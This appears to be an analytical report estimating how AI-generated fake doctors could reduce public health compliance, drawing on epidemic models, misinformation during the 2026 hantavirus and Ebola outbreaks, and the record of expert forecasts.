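Outbreaks can grow in some communities even when national compliance is high. Suppose 80% of a country's 50 million people comply with the measure in the first example, so Rt is 0.90 and the epidemic should fade. Now suppose 2.5 million of the country's people live in communities where only 40% comply, while 82% comply elsewhere. The national average is still 80%, but if people in those communities mostly meet one another, Rt there is 1.70 and about 1.7 million of them could catch the virus.

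A fake doctor's effect also depends on how concentrated the lost compliance is. If the measure is a vaccine and Hale's 6,000 lost vaccinations are spread evenly over 50 million adults, Rt rises by about 0.0002. If they all fall in a town of 100,000 adults, compliance there drops by six percentage points and Rt rises by 0.12. Language could produce such clusters, because synthetic doctors already post in at least seven languages, and people who share a minority language often live near each other and may see the same videos.

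Clustering among misinformed people can protect others or help the virus persist, depending on how easily it spreads. DeVerna and colleagues used their simpler model to vary how much misinformed people mixed with one another. When the virus spread easily, nearly all of the misinformed group caught it however they mixed, and keeping the groups apart spared some of the others. When it spread too slowly to survive among careful people alone, clustering let it persist in the misinformed group. At some transmission rates in between, total infections were highest when the groups were partly separate, because misinformed people had enough contact with one another to keep the virus going and enough with others to pass it on.

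### Measles, Ebola and respiratory viruses

The more contagious a disease is, the more harm it does to lose a percentage point of vaccination coverage. Researchers usually put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18. If it is 15 and the vaccine is 97% effective, about 96% of people must be vaccinated to keep Rt below 1, and each percentage point of coverage lost raises Rt by about 0.15.

In a working paper, Giaccherini and co-authors matched Italian tweets about vaccines from 2013 to 2018 with local health records. They found that a 10-point rise in antivaccine sentiment cut coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by 0.43 percentage points and led to 2.1 more hospitalisations per 100,000 residents among vulnerable groups. A 0.43-point fall in coverage would raise the Rt of measles by about 0.06, as much as a three-point fall in the first example, but only if it lasted for many years,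 because each year's children are a small part of the population.

Ebola spreads less easily than the respiratory virus. *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes* (2021) lists the WHO's R0 estimates for the West African epidemic as 1.71 in Guinea, 1.83 in Liberia and 2.02 in Sierra Leone. With a measure that blocks 80% of transmission, compliance of 52% to 63% would hold Rt at 1, compared with the 75% needed for that virus.

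In an Ebola outbreak, however, transmission depends almost entirely on the compliance of patients and those close to them, because the virus spreads through the body fluids of people who are sick or have died. Suppose a patient who goes to a treatment centre and has a safe burial infects 0.5 people on average, while one whose family hides them at home infects three. Rt reaches 1 when families hide 20% of patients. At 15% it is about 0.88, and at 23% about 1.08. In an outbreak of 200 patients, the difference between 15% and 23% is 16 families.

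A synthetic health official could influence 16 families without changing the results of any national survey. The average effect on viewers, which most experiments measure, is therefore a poor guide to the danger in an Ebola outbreak. A video with few viewers could do more harm than one with millions if those few live where the virus is spreading. Ebola is also far deadlier than the coronavirus, and has killed about half of the people it infected in past outbreaks. But it takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, compared with about five days for the early coronavirus, so officials have more time to find contacts before they infect others.

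### Why a few days can cost more than a few points

Early in an outbreak, late compliance can cause more infections than slightly lower compliance. In the earlier example of a virus with an R0 of 2.5, suppose there are 100 new infections per generation when a government announces the measure. If 75% of people comply at once, the number stays at 100, and 20 generations produce 2,000 infections. If compliance is permanently three percentage points lower, they produce about 3,900. If 75% comply but everyone starts one generation late, new infections first rise to 250 per generation and stay there, producing 5,000 over 20 generations.

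Fake doctors would delay only some compliers. If they delayed one in five by a single generation of infection, the total would be 2,600, about the same as from permanently losing 1.2 points of compliance. A falsehood that nobody believes a week later can therefore do lasting damage, because the infections it caused lead to more.

The Fox News study by Bursztyn and colleagues fits this pattern. With an R0 of 2.5 and five-day generations, a countywide delay of about a day and a half would be enough to produce the 30% gap in cases that they linked to Sean Hannity's slower-reacting audience.

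Vaccination works more slowly, but delay matters there too. A viewer who decides to "wait and see" after watching Hale and gets vaccinated two months later still counts as vaccinated in the year's final figures. If a wave peaks during those two months, she faces it unprotected and may infect other people. A study that compared only final coverage would miss Hale's effect on her.

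## What the 2026 hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks showed

Health officials announced two outbreaks within two weeks in May 2026, when convincing fake videos of doctors already cost almost nothing to make. They needed very little from the public in the smaller one, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. In the Ebola epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is still spreading, they have needed families to hand over their sick and their dead. No AI-generated expert is known to have reached a large audience in either outbreak, which is somewhat reassuring, though less than it seems.

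### Thirteen cases and 653 contacts

On 2 May, Britain told the WHO about severe respiratory illness aboard the MV *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged cruise ship that had sailed from Argentina a month earlier. The cause was the Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to pass between people, mostly through close and prolonged contact. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents. In its July update, the WHO (2026) counted 13 cases, 12 confirmed, and three deaths. Everyone infected had travelled on the ship.

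Health authorities in 33 countries and territories followed up people who might have caught the virus. By 2 July, 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine and 336 low-risk contacts had finished monitoring themselves for symptoms. Almost no one else had official advice to follow, and there was no vaccine or stay-at-home order. Even if a fake doctor had persuaded ten million Europeans that the virus was a hoax, almost none of them would have had any advice to ignore. The outbreak therefore produced no vaccination or travel figures that could show an effect on compliance.

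### What people shared about hantavirus

During the hantavirus outbreak, a real video spread widely with a false caption. On 7 May, a Threads user posted a clip of the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, and wrote above it that the WHO had confirmed 149 new cases. The post drew 70,000 reactions and more than 32,000 shares. Thai PBS's *Distorted WHO briefing falsely claims 149 Hantavirus infections* (2026) reports that two AI detectors found no sign of AI in the clip, and traces it to a video on the WHO's YouTube channel. In the original, Tedros reported eight cases, said that more were possible and called the risk to the public low.

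Other popular claims were COVID-19 theories applied to hantavirus. Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster (2026), in *Staged claims and Israeli hoaxes*, describe a post on X, viewed more than 4 million times, that hinted Moderna had known about the outbreak in advance. Its evidence was a screenshot of a real article from July 2024 about early work on a hantavirus vaccine. Science Feedback's *Hantavirus outbreak reignites COVID misinformation tropes* covers a claim that 98% of volunteers in a trial of an Andes vaccine had suffered adverse events. Like the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a COVID-19 vaccination, the claim was accurate but misleading. The trial had 48 participants, most of the reactions were mild or moderate, and none was serious.

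AI produced some of the falsehoods, including a video of rats on a truck and a map that exaggerated the outbreak, but neither was a synthetic expert. The map, like the claim of 149 cases, would probably make people more cautious in the short run, but people who have seen several inflated counts may pay less attention to an accurate one.

The AI-made falsehood with the largest audience may have been an answer from Grok, the chatbot on X. Users asked it what "hanta" means in Hebrew, and it answered that the word meant a scam or a lie. The slang word with that meaning is *khartah*, and Grok later corrected itself, but people had already used the answer as proof that the virus was a hoax or an Israeli plot. Some of the posts asking the question had millions of views, though not everyone who saw them will have read the reply.

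Some of the material cannot be classified as AI-generated or not. Nehring and Sittig (2026), in *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak*, report that channels linked to a Russian disinformation campaign circulated fake front pages of Western newspapers announcing a widespread outbreak in France. The forgers may have used AI, but ordinary editing software would have been enough. The New York Times' *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is Resurrecting Covid-Era Misinformation Tactics* cites experts who say that AI tools have made it easier for influencers to spread false messages. A language model could well have written many of the captions, which would have saved time, but the ideas in them had been circulating since 2020.

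The best-known medical source of the false claims was a real doctor, Mary Talley Bowden, an American ear, nose and throat specialist. She wrote on X that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people had wrongly promoted as a cure for COVID-19, "should work against" hantavirus. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former congresswoman, reposted it. Science Feedback notes that many of the accounts spreading hantavirus claims had built large, receptive audiences during COVID-19. A new synthetic doctor starts without such an audience and, unlike a real doctor, can be exposed as fake.

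### An epidemic nearly a thousand times larger

Insecurity Insight's *Ebola Business* (2026) reports that the WHO heard on 5 May of an illness killing many people in Mongbwalu, a town in Ituri province. On 15 May a laboratory identified it as Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species with no approved vaccine or treatment. The WHO declared an international emergency two days later.

By 3 June, Congo had 363 confirmed Ebola cases. By 2 December it had 12,550, and 6,209 of those patients had died, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had reached eight provinces, but Ituri and neighbouring North Kivu still had more than 90% of the new cases.

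Without a vaccine, officials depend on public cooperation with tracing, treatment and safe burial. In the two months before December, health workers followed up 79% to 84% of contacts each week, below their 95% target. The WHO's reasons include armed insecurity, lack of money and transport, poor mobile coverage, people moving around and fear in the community. False beliefs can explain only some of these problems, although they also contribute to the insecurity. At the end of November, officials said attacks on health teams and misinformation were still making the outbreak harder to stop (Associated Press, *Ebola death toll in Congo exceeds 6,000 as health workers endure attacks*, 2026).

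### Rumours and attacks

Rumours began in Mongbwalu before anyone there had heard of Ebola. DW, the German broadcaster, quotes residents who recalled that the town blamed its first deaths on a coffin that killed people. Another rumour was that aid workers were spreading the virus with their car aerials. In late May an angry crowd gathered at the town's hospital, and arsonists attacked.

Other attacks began with a dispute over a body. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that friends of a 30-year-old footballer in Rwampara could not believe that Ebola had killed him and stormed the hospital to take back his body. Health workers and six patients fled. In Bunia, the provincial capital, a crowd at a cemetery tried to open a coffin because of a rumour, spreading in the town and online, that it was empty. They beat the Red Cross volunteers with spades and machetes, injuring four. Two of the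 four had to be flown to Kinshasa for treatment, ADF Magazine (2026) reports.

*They said it isn't real*, a report by the BBC's verification team, counted 12 cases of resistance to Ebola control measures by early July and confirmed seven of them from social media footage. The team thinks the true number is higher because incidents in remote areas may go unreported.

The link between a rumour and an attack is often less clear than these accounts suggest. *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026), by Insecurity Insight, which tracks violence against aid and health workers, lists six incidents between 15 and 20 June. In two, armed men seized people, taking a mother and her infected daughter from a hospital in Butembo and five response workers in Ituri. In a third, unidentified people smashed up a health centre at night. Residents carried out the other three, and only one of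 these entries gives a motive. It says that people in Beni who beat two health workers reportedly accused them of inventing the disease for money. The BBC, describing what appears to be the same attack, says the attackers blamed the workers for deaths in their community, which is a different belief and would need a different answer from officials.

Less visible kinds of non-compliance may matter more for transmission. A Red Cross official told the BBC that some families had fled when a relative died, leaving the body behind, because they feared quarantine. AFP reports that patients seek care very late and families withhold information from contact tracers. In the earlier example of 200 Ebola patients, 16 more families hiding a patient were enough to turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one.

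Some of these fears contain a good deal of truth. The Red Cross official said that people see treatment centres as places "where, when you go, you die", and about half of the confirmed patients in this epidemic have died. In 2019, attackers struck a Doctors Without Borders centre in the same country. In Michigan Public's *Why are people attacking Ebola clinics?* (2026), the organisation's Swiss president, Micaela Serafini, recalls that people believed staff were killing everyone who came in. They drew this false conclusion from a very high death rate they could see for themselves.

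The same is true of "Ebola business", the belief that officials and aid groups invent or prolong outbreaks for the money. It was the main harmful theme in the comments that Insecurity Insight read in June. Commenters backed it up with the complaint that front-line health workers had gone five or six months without pay. Others asked how patients could have recovered from a disease that officials had called untreatable. (Many patients survive with fluids and other supportive care, but few official messages seem to have explained this.)

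### How much of the rumour was synthetic

The evidence so far from the 2026 hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks shows very little about the effect of synthetic media on public health compliance. The BBC report names no AI-made item. AFP's example is a clip of a woman who says she is in Congo and that the only Ebola is "on social media and on international media". The clip had more than 41,000 likes. AFP does not describe it as AI-made, and anyone could have filmed a clip like it on a phone in 2014.

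Nehring and Sittig quote Ange Adihe Kasongo, founder of the Congolese fact-checking site Balobaki Check, who says that misinformation in rural areas starts in conversations within the community before it reaches social media. Miners told her that a "ghost coffin" had brought the disease. By 25 May her site was checking viral French-language TikTok videos that called Ebola a political fabrication by the president.

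On the day of the WHO's declaration, "AI-powered conspiracy channels" in the United States posted about Ebola, as did anti-vaccine activists, health influencers and supplement sellers, according to Nehring and Sittig. They found that none of the posts drew a significant audience. This is the clearest direct observation of how AI-assisted accounts fared in either outbreak, but it covers only the first days.

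In *The Ebola Disinformation Playbook Activated in Under 12 Hours*, Gounder (2026) searched TikTok, Instagram and YouTube and found 640 Ebola videos with 68 million views in the first 48 hours. A separate search for phrases such as "ebola bioweapon" and "ebola cure" returned 50 videos with 2.6 million views, less than 4% as many views. This is at best a rough guide to how much of the audience saw false claims, because some of the 50 videos may have been debunking them and a false video need not use any of those phrases.

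Gounder's examples also support the earlier guess that sellers of remedies would move into a pandemic quickly. Within two days, an account that sells a zinc and vitamin D supplement had tagged a single video with Ebola, norovirus and hantavirus, and an astrologer with nearly 100,000 followers was blaming the planets and offering paid readings. Gounder does not identify any of these accounts as synthetic. One user on X claimed that the Ebola outbreak was staged on a film set, and offered as proof a photograph of health workers in protective suits boarding a ship. The photograph was apparently real, and showed the evacuation of the *Hondius* in Tenerife a week earlier.

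In Congo, Insecurity Insight collected about 11,500 public posts and read nearly 17,800 comments between 14 May and 22 June. It estimated that 2% to 6% of the comments each week were harmful, for example because they denied the epidemic or called it a bioweapon. The estimate came from keywords, which miss sarcasm and hints, so the true share is probably higher. The harmful comments were scattered and seemed uncoordinated. In the last week, most of the argument was about politics and the national football team.

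That last week had the lowest share of harmful comments of the six weeks, about 2%, and it was also the week of the six incidents. The number of harmful comments also fell, from about 160 the week before to about 90. Online hostility was therefore a poor guide to violence on the ground. Geography may explain some of this. More than half of the week's posts came from Kinshasa, on the other side of the country, and only about 15% came from North Kivu and the old Orientale province, which included Ituri.

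Nehring and Sittig found conspiracy theories "highly prevalent" in comments under Ebola reports by international broadcasters such as DW. This does not contradict the Congolese figures, because those pages draw a worldwide audience and the researchers give no percentage. It does suggest that someone who reads only the comments under international news would overestimate how many Congolese people deny the epidemic.

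Surveys on the ground found much more disbelief than appeared in the comments. ActionAid, a charity working in Ituri, estimates that nearly one in three people there does not believe Ebola is real, and many of them see it as a spiritual matter or as sorcery. In the earlier survey by Claude and colleagues, 12% called Ebola a fabrication. The two figures do not show that disbelief has grown, because a person who blames sorcery is not saying that officials made the disease up.

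Older distrust explains much of this. Jean-Vivien Mombouli, who has advised governments in the region on Ebola, told the BBC that people in eastern Congo are very distrustful of anything from outside, including their own central government. Decades of war and competition for gold and coltan have given them reasons for this. Rumours had also led to killings there shortly before this epidemic. Reuters' *Fake rumors, real killings* (2026) describes a panic in Tshopo province in October 2025 over an imaginary disease said to shrink men's genitals. The story spread from village to village, people posted testimonials online, and mobs killed four health workers who were doing vaccination research.

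### Answering the rumours

Health workers and broadcasters answered many of the rumours in Ituri by radio. *As Ebola spreads in Congo* (Kabumba and Adetayo, 2026) describes a daily 45-minute programme on a Bunia station where health specialists take questions from callers. Insecurity Insight examined 508 clips from six Congolese stations in one week of June and found that presenters and guests repeated false claims only to correct them. In May, stations mostly had to answer talk of witchcraft and curses, but by late June they were answering claims that organisations had invented the epidemic for money. The clips don't show whether listeners believed what they heard.

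Official communication online had mixed results. Nehring and Sittig commissioned a sample of about 30,000 posts on X, in which health authorities and established news outlets dominated the discussion in May. In June the Congolese authorities launched an online campaign against mistrust (allAfrica, *Ebola Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo As Misinformation Hampers Response*, 2026). That month the government's spokesman dismissed an aid organisation's warning about gaps in the response as alarmist. People who replied accused his government of embezzlement and lying, and Insecurity Insight saw no support for his criticism of the aid groups.

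Some doubts call for practical changes. A father of seven in Bunia told Kabumba and Adetayo that the hospital did not separate people with Ebola from people with flu, and he concluded from this that the whole thing was about money. Separate wards would probably do more to change his mind than another radio jingle.

### What fact-checkers could have missed

The reports from both outbreaks suggest that synthetic material was a small part of the falsehoods that became widely visible, but they provide much less evidence about the rest. Fact-checkers pick already popular claims that they can check, usually in languages they read. They can trace a reused photograph to its source, but they cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote a comment. Insecurity Insight suspects that footage of attacks passes through private WhatsApp groups before it reaches X, though it could not confirm this. A cloned voice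 in one of those groups might never reach a fact-checker.

The sample is also small. If synthetic content had helped to start a fifth of all attacks on the Ebola response, a random sample of 12 attacks would still include no such attacks about one time in 15. The BBC's 12 were not a random sample, since seven came with footage, and the team was trying to establish whether the incidents had happened rather than where each rumour began.

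It is even harder to establish whether any of these falsehoods changed what people did. Wessam Mankoula of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention told the BBC that false rumours delay care and fuel attacks, and responders' accounts support this. But a growing epidemic may also make attacks more common, because there are more bodies to bury and more families to quarantine, and rumours increase as it grows. The same problem made it hard to learn anything from counts of COVID-19 posts.

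The earlier attacks are the best available baseline for judging the effect of synthetic media. Crowds attacked treatment centres in 2019 and killed four researchers in Tshopo in 2025 over stories that did not require AI. Showing that synthetic content had made matters worse would require evidence of a difference from that record, such as more attacks per hundred patients in districts where a particular fake had circulated.

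## What expert forecasters predict and how accurate they have been

The outbreaks of 2026 do not show what synthetic experts would do in a large pandemic, so a forecaster might ask specialists instead.

Experts give threat ratings, event probabilities or effect-size predictions, and people often call all three forecasts. A threat rating measures how worrying someone finds a danger, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. An event probability is the chance that something will happen by a given date. An effect-size prediction is an estimate of how much one thing will change another, for example that fake doctors will lower vaccination by half a percentage point. Only this last type addresses how much synthetic media will change compliance. An expert could give a threat rating of 6 whether they expected vaccination to fall by 0.1 percentage points or by ten, and a nearly certain event can have almost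 no effect.

None of the surveys and platforms described below asked by how many percentage points synthetic media would reduce compliance. However, researchers have asked people to predict the effects of health messages and then measured those effects, which gives some idea of how far to trust such a forecast.

### Fifty-four specialists on a seven-point scale

Loth, Kappes and Pahl surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026 for *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026). Respondents rated the threat from AI-generated text, images, audio and video in politics, health, finance and social life on a scale from 1 (not threatening) to 7 (extremely threatening). In politics, they rated video highest, at 6.31. In health, they rated text highest, at 5.80, followed by images and video (both 5.13) and audio (5.02).

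The confidence intervals for the four health ratings overlap, so the order may be due to chance. The same 54 people rated all four formats, so a sharper test would compare each person's rating of text with their rating of video. The researchers did not report such a test, but they have published their data.

They suggest that respondents rated text highest because health misinformation reaches people mainly in writing. The investigators who counted fake doctors looked mostly at videos, so their counts can't show whether this is right.

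The sample is a bigger problem than the intervals. The researchers invited 454 people, and 11.9% answered. People worried about AI disinformation were probably the most likely to reply. AI researchers and developers made up 39% of respondents, and people who study or report on disinformation made up 26%. The results list seven occupational groups, none of which is public health. About 91% of respondents worked in Europe or North America and none in Africa or Latin America, although the largest health emergency of 2026 is in Congo.

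When Loth and colleagues asked about the most urgent risks, 78% of respondents chose election interference through deepfake video. Yet Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now*, had already judged AI disinformation campaigns "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected" in that year's elections. CREST's *Disinformation* (2025) summarises a talk in which Professor Jacob Shapiro similarly said that people often overstate the impact of online influence campaigns in general. The respondents may still be right about future elections, but people can clearly rate a risk as urgent when little harm has been measured.

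### Forecasters and specialists in 2023

Event probabilities are easier to check. In June 2023 the forecasting platform INFER (later the RAND Forecasting Initiative) put six questions about AI and disinformation to its own forecasters and to attendees of the Phoenix Challenge, a seminar series on influence operations. The attendees included defence delegations, executives and policymakers from allied countries, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Disinformation Challenge* (2023).

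Frick (2023), in *INFER crowd and expert forecasts shape a talk for government officials*, reports that INFER's forecasters thought change less likely than the specialists did on all six questions. He gives both groups' figures for two of them. The specialists gave a 54% chance that a country would ban OpenAI's models, and the forecasters gave 36%. On the use of provenance standards such as C2PA, the specialists gave 42% and the forecasters 29%.

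The ban question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a country ban or take regulatory actions that ultimately block access* (2023), covered only June to October 2023, and the crowd's forecast had fallen below 3% when the question closed. The provenance figures probably belong to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, or Twitter enable digital provenance*, since the forecasters' reasons were about technology platforms. None of the four platforms added a digital provenance feature in 2023.

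Forecasting platforms often score a probability by squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 29% forecast scores 0.08 and a 42% forecast scores 0.18. Both groups expected too much change, and the specialists' score was about twice as high.

The other questions seem to have turned out the same way. None of the platforms named in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 June 2024, will Facebook, WhatsApp, Messenger, or Twitter announce* (2023) announced labels for AI-written posts before the deadline. World ID, a system for proving that a user is human, had fewer than 4 million sign-ups on the date set by RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many people will have signed up for World ID* (2023). Forecasters gave a final probability of 4% that any of the three large news organisations in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will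 the New York Times, CBC, or BBC announce* (2023) would publish only photos and videos with provenance records.

The crowd's final forecasts are a poor test of foresight, even though they look much better than its June ones. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed, when few days were left for anything to happen. The deadlines were also at most a year away, which favours anyone who expects things to stay as they are.

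The remaining question was whether Meta would report in 2023 that an influence operation might have used a large language model. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* (2023) resolved as no, after a final forecast of 16%. But Meta had described a Turkish operation whose profile photos were probably AI-generated. The organisers had to clarify that only text from a language model would count, and with broader wording the question would have resolved as yes. The answer also depended on what Meta noticed and chose to publish.

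Forecasters have correctly predicted harm from a deepfake at least once. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's probabilities into one, 211 forecasters gave a 75% chance that a deepfake causing real damage would make a major front page in 2023, and one did (*In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage*, 2022). That required only one harmful deepfake, whereas a fall in national vaccination would require thousands of people to change what they do.

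### How often a large emergency comes

How often synthetic experts could reduce compliance in a health emergency depends on how often such emergencies occur. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including specialists and "superforecasters", who have a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, or roughly one every four years. If such emergencies occur at random, the chance of one starting in any given year is a little over one in five.

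The current Ebola epidemic, with more than 6,000 confirmed deaths, may become one of the two. But it also shows why the count is a loose guide, since an emergency can kill 10,000 people in a few provinces without requiring most of the world's population to do anything.

Forecast probabilities vary widely with the size of the event. On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will the US declare a new public health emergency*, 39 forecasters put the chance at 79%, and the question has already resolved as yes. On the same site, 238 forecasters gave a 10% chance of a major natural pandemic by 2026, a question Anthony asked in *Pandemic series*. The site's forecast that a new pathogen would kill more than 25 million people between 2022 and 2031 was 4%. Any estimate that multiplies a loss of compliance by "the chance of a pandemic" therefore depends on which of these events is meant.

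Nobody can yet check how well the tournament's participants predicted health emergencies, because those questions cover the period to 2030. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two crude rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat extending the trend.

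Participants also badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

The errors therefore ran in opposite directions. People in the 2022 tournament expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while those in the 2023 comparison expected governments and platforms to react to it faster than they did. If the same is true of synthetic experts, forecasters will tend to underestimate how good the fakes become and overestimate how quickly governments and platforms respond. This pattern is tentative because it rests on a handful of questions answered by different people.

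### Predicting what a message will do

The closest track record for this forecast is that of social scientists who tried to predict behaviour and attitudes during COVID-19. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments. In the first, 86 teams received more than three years of American data and predicted monthly values from May 2020 to April 2021 for 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias.

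On average, the teams were no more accurate than 802 members of the public. They beat all three simple statistical methods (the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend) on only one of the 12 measures. In the second tournament, which began in November 2020 with six more months of data, teams beat all three on five measures. Teams were more accurate if they had subject expertise, had members from several disciplines, used simple models and relied on earlier data.

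None of the 12 measures was compliance, and the first year of a pandemic is unusually hard to predict. But forecasters would face the same difficulty in the next pandemic when predicting whether people will believe a deepfake of a doctor.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* (Dimant, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) compared the predicted effects of pro-mask messages with the measured effects. In an earlier experiment, 4,931 Americans saw either one of seven pro-mask messages or a baseline message, and the researchers found no evidence that any of the seven worked better than the baseline. They then asked 1,034 people who did not know the results to predict them. Academics and professionals who apply behavioural science were more accurate than laypeople, but all the groups overestimated the effects. Most of the overestimate came from predictions about Democrats. For Republicans, the gap between forecast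 and result was not statistically significant.

The forecasters were also almost unable to predict which messages would work best. Across all 56 predicted effects, the correlation between the average forecast and the result was −0.03. They did much better at predicting the attitudes, intentions and pledges of people who saw only the baseline message, where the correlation was 0.82.

The forecast here is the difference between two levels of compliance, one with synthetic experts and one without. Specialists might predict reasonably well how many people will get vaccinated in the next pandemic and still be unable to say how much synthetic experts will lower that number. Asking for both levels and subtracting one from the other would not help. If each answer were off by five points and the errors were unrelated, the difference would typically be off by about seven points, far more than the effect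 itself, which may be a few tenths of a point.

The largest comparison of forecasts with real vaccinations comes from Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*. They randomly assigned 3.66 million patients of an American pharmacy chain to receive either one of eight pairs of text reminders about a COVID-19 booster or no reminders. One version also offered a free ride to and from the pharmacy. Both laypeople and behavioural scientists with doctorates predicted that this version would increase vaccination most.

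Reminders raised booster uptake within 30 days by an average of 1.05 percentage points, from about 5%. The version offering a free ride added 0.97 points and the plain reminder 1.00, so the ride had no extra effect. Another version, meant to counter misinformation, included a link to official facts and a pharmacist's phone number. It raised uptake by 0.95 points, the lowest of the eight, though the difference from the plain reminder could easily be chance. All the patients had already had their first COVID-19 vaccinations, so few can have been committed refusers.

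The measured effects of vaccination reminders are a useful benchmark for expert forecasts. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022), text reminders raised flu vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points among Walmart customers. If messages from a customer's own pharmacy change vaccination by one or two points, an expert who predicts that clips from an unknown fake doctor will lower it by five points needs to explain why the effect would be larger. It may be larger because reminders mostly help people who are already willing, and a feed can show fake doctors every day for months.

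Researchers have some skill at forecasting. *Can large language models help predict results* compares researchers' forecasts for a complex behavioural study with those of people recruited at the University of Auckland. On average, the researchers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.61 with the results, against 0.38 for the Auckland group. The researchers could therefore often tell stronger effects from weaker ones, which the people predicting the mask messages could not.

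### How much weight expert opinion deserves

People who predicted the effects of messages mostly overestimated them. A specialist's guess about how much synthetic experts would reduce compliance is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and measured effects, such as those from the Facebook and television studies, are a better starting point. Specialists are more useful for identifying what makes an effect larger or smaller. For example, a Congolese radio presenter knows which rumours a fake health official could exploit in Ituri, which no experiment in Britain or the United States can show.

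There are two reasons not to discount high guesses too heavily. The forecasters who overestimated effects were predicting those of short messages that support official advice, and nobody has checked how well people predict the effects of messages that oppose it. Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress, so specialists may underestimate the harm if it depends mainly on what synthetic doctors can do in three years, such as holding a daily conversation with each follower.

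Anyone commissioning a new survey should ask for estimates in percentage points, take the median of many answers, and compare it with a forecast of no effect. Even with many respondents, the result would still be based on opinion.

### Two questions for the next emergency

A forecasting platform can score a question only if someone will measure the outcome and publish it by a set date. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, leaving an archive of 298 scored questions, but other platforms could ask about synthetic experts before the next emergency begins. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that good policy is extremely hard to make without measuring the technology's material impact. The two questions below ask for numbers, not a yes or no.

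*On the 60th day after the WHO next declares an international health emergency, how many of the 100 most-viewed English-language YouTube videos about the disease will feature a synthetic expert?* Reviewers would select the videos using YouTube's public view counts. Two teams would judge every video separately, a third would settle disagreements, and they would publish the count by day 90. The Korean count of 24 fake-expert videos in 100 is a natural starting point for a forecast.

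The reviewers' mistakes would not cancel out. Suppose they did as well as the trained participants in the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, who identified 74% of fake images and 80% of real ones. They would report about 15 synthetic experts if the list contained 10 synthetic and 40 real ones, and about 19 if it contained 24 synthetic and 6 real ones. The reported number would rise by about a quarter, although the true number had more than doubled.

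Platform labels would not solve this. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* gives figures for posts carrying its "AI info" label over 29 days in October 2024, but the company says its method is still evolving and may miss some AI-edited content. Such a label also does not distinguish a video of a fake lung specialist from an AI-generated video of a cat. The organisers would have to decide in advance whether a real doctor with an AI-translated voice counts, or they would have the same trouble as the organisers of the Meta question. They would also need to save the list every day, because YouTube might remove some of the videos before day 60.

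The other question is about behaviour. *In the next emergency in which a country offers a new vaccine to all adults, how many percentage points lower will first-dose coverage be after 60 days in postal areas where a platform limits videos of synthetic experts one week late than in areas where it limits them at once?* This question would test the staggered removal suggested earlier, and the platform would publish its random list of areas beforehand. The health ministry's vaccination register would supply the coverage figures by day 120. If no platform agreed to take part, the organisers would have to cancel the question.

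The main difficulty is that the difference is probably too small to detect. If there were 10,000 postal areas, half in each group, and coverage varied between them by about two points (one standard deviation) after adjusting for past vaccination rates, the comparison would reliably detect only differences above about 0.11 points. If synthetic experts lowered vaccination by 0.1 points over the whole 60 days, one week of their videos would account for about 0.01. The comparison would therefore most likely find no detectable difference, even if the videos did some harm. That result would still be useful, because it would make a total loss of a point or more over the 60 days unlikely.

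The comparison would also miss some of the effect. The platform could limit only the fakes it had found, people would forward clips on WhatsApp to relatives in other areas, and a newspaper story exposing a fake doctor would make readers in both groups of areas more suspicious of real doctors.

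## A worked estimate and the assumptions that move it most

There is no expert forecast to start from, so this estimate uses effects that researchers have measured. It covers only vaccination in a country like the United States, because vaccination is the only kind of compliance for which a single team, Allen, Watts and Rand, has estimated the audience, the persuasive effect and the change in behaviour. Isolation and safe burial would need separate calculations, and nobody has the figures for them.

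### The calculation

The loss of compliance, in percentage points, is roughly

loss = B × (mE × mP − 1) × b

B is the amount by which sceptical content lowered intention to get vaccinated during COVID-19, averaged over everyone on the platform. The multiplier mE is the factor by which AI increases views of such content, and mP is the factor by which it increases the effect of an average view. The intention-to-behaviour ratio, b, is 0.56. Subtracting 1 removes the harm that human-made content would do anyway, so if AI changes nothing, both multipliers are 1 and the loss is zero. The terms before b replace r × p in the formula used for "Dr Martin Hale", the invented lung specialist.

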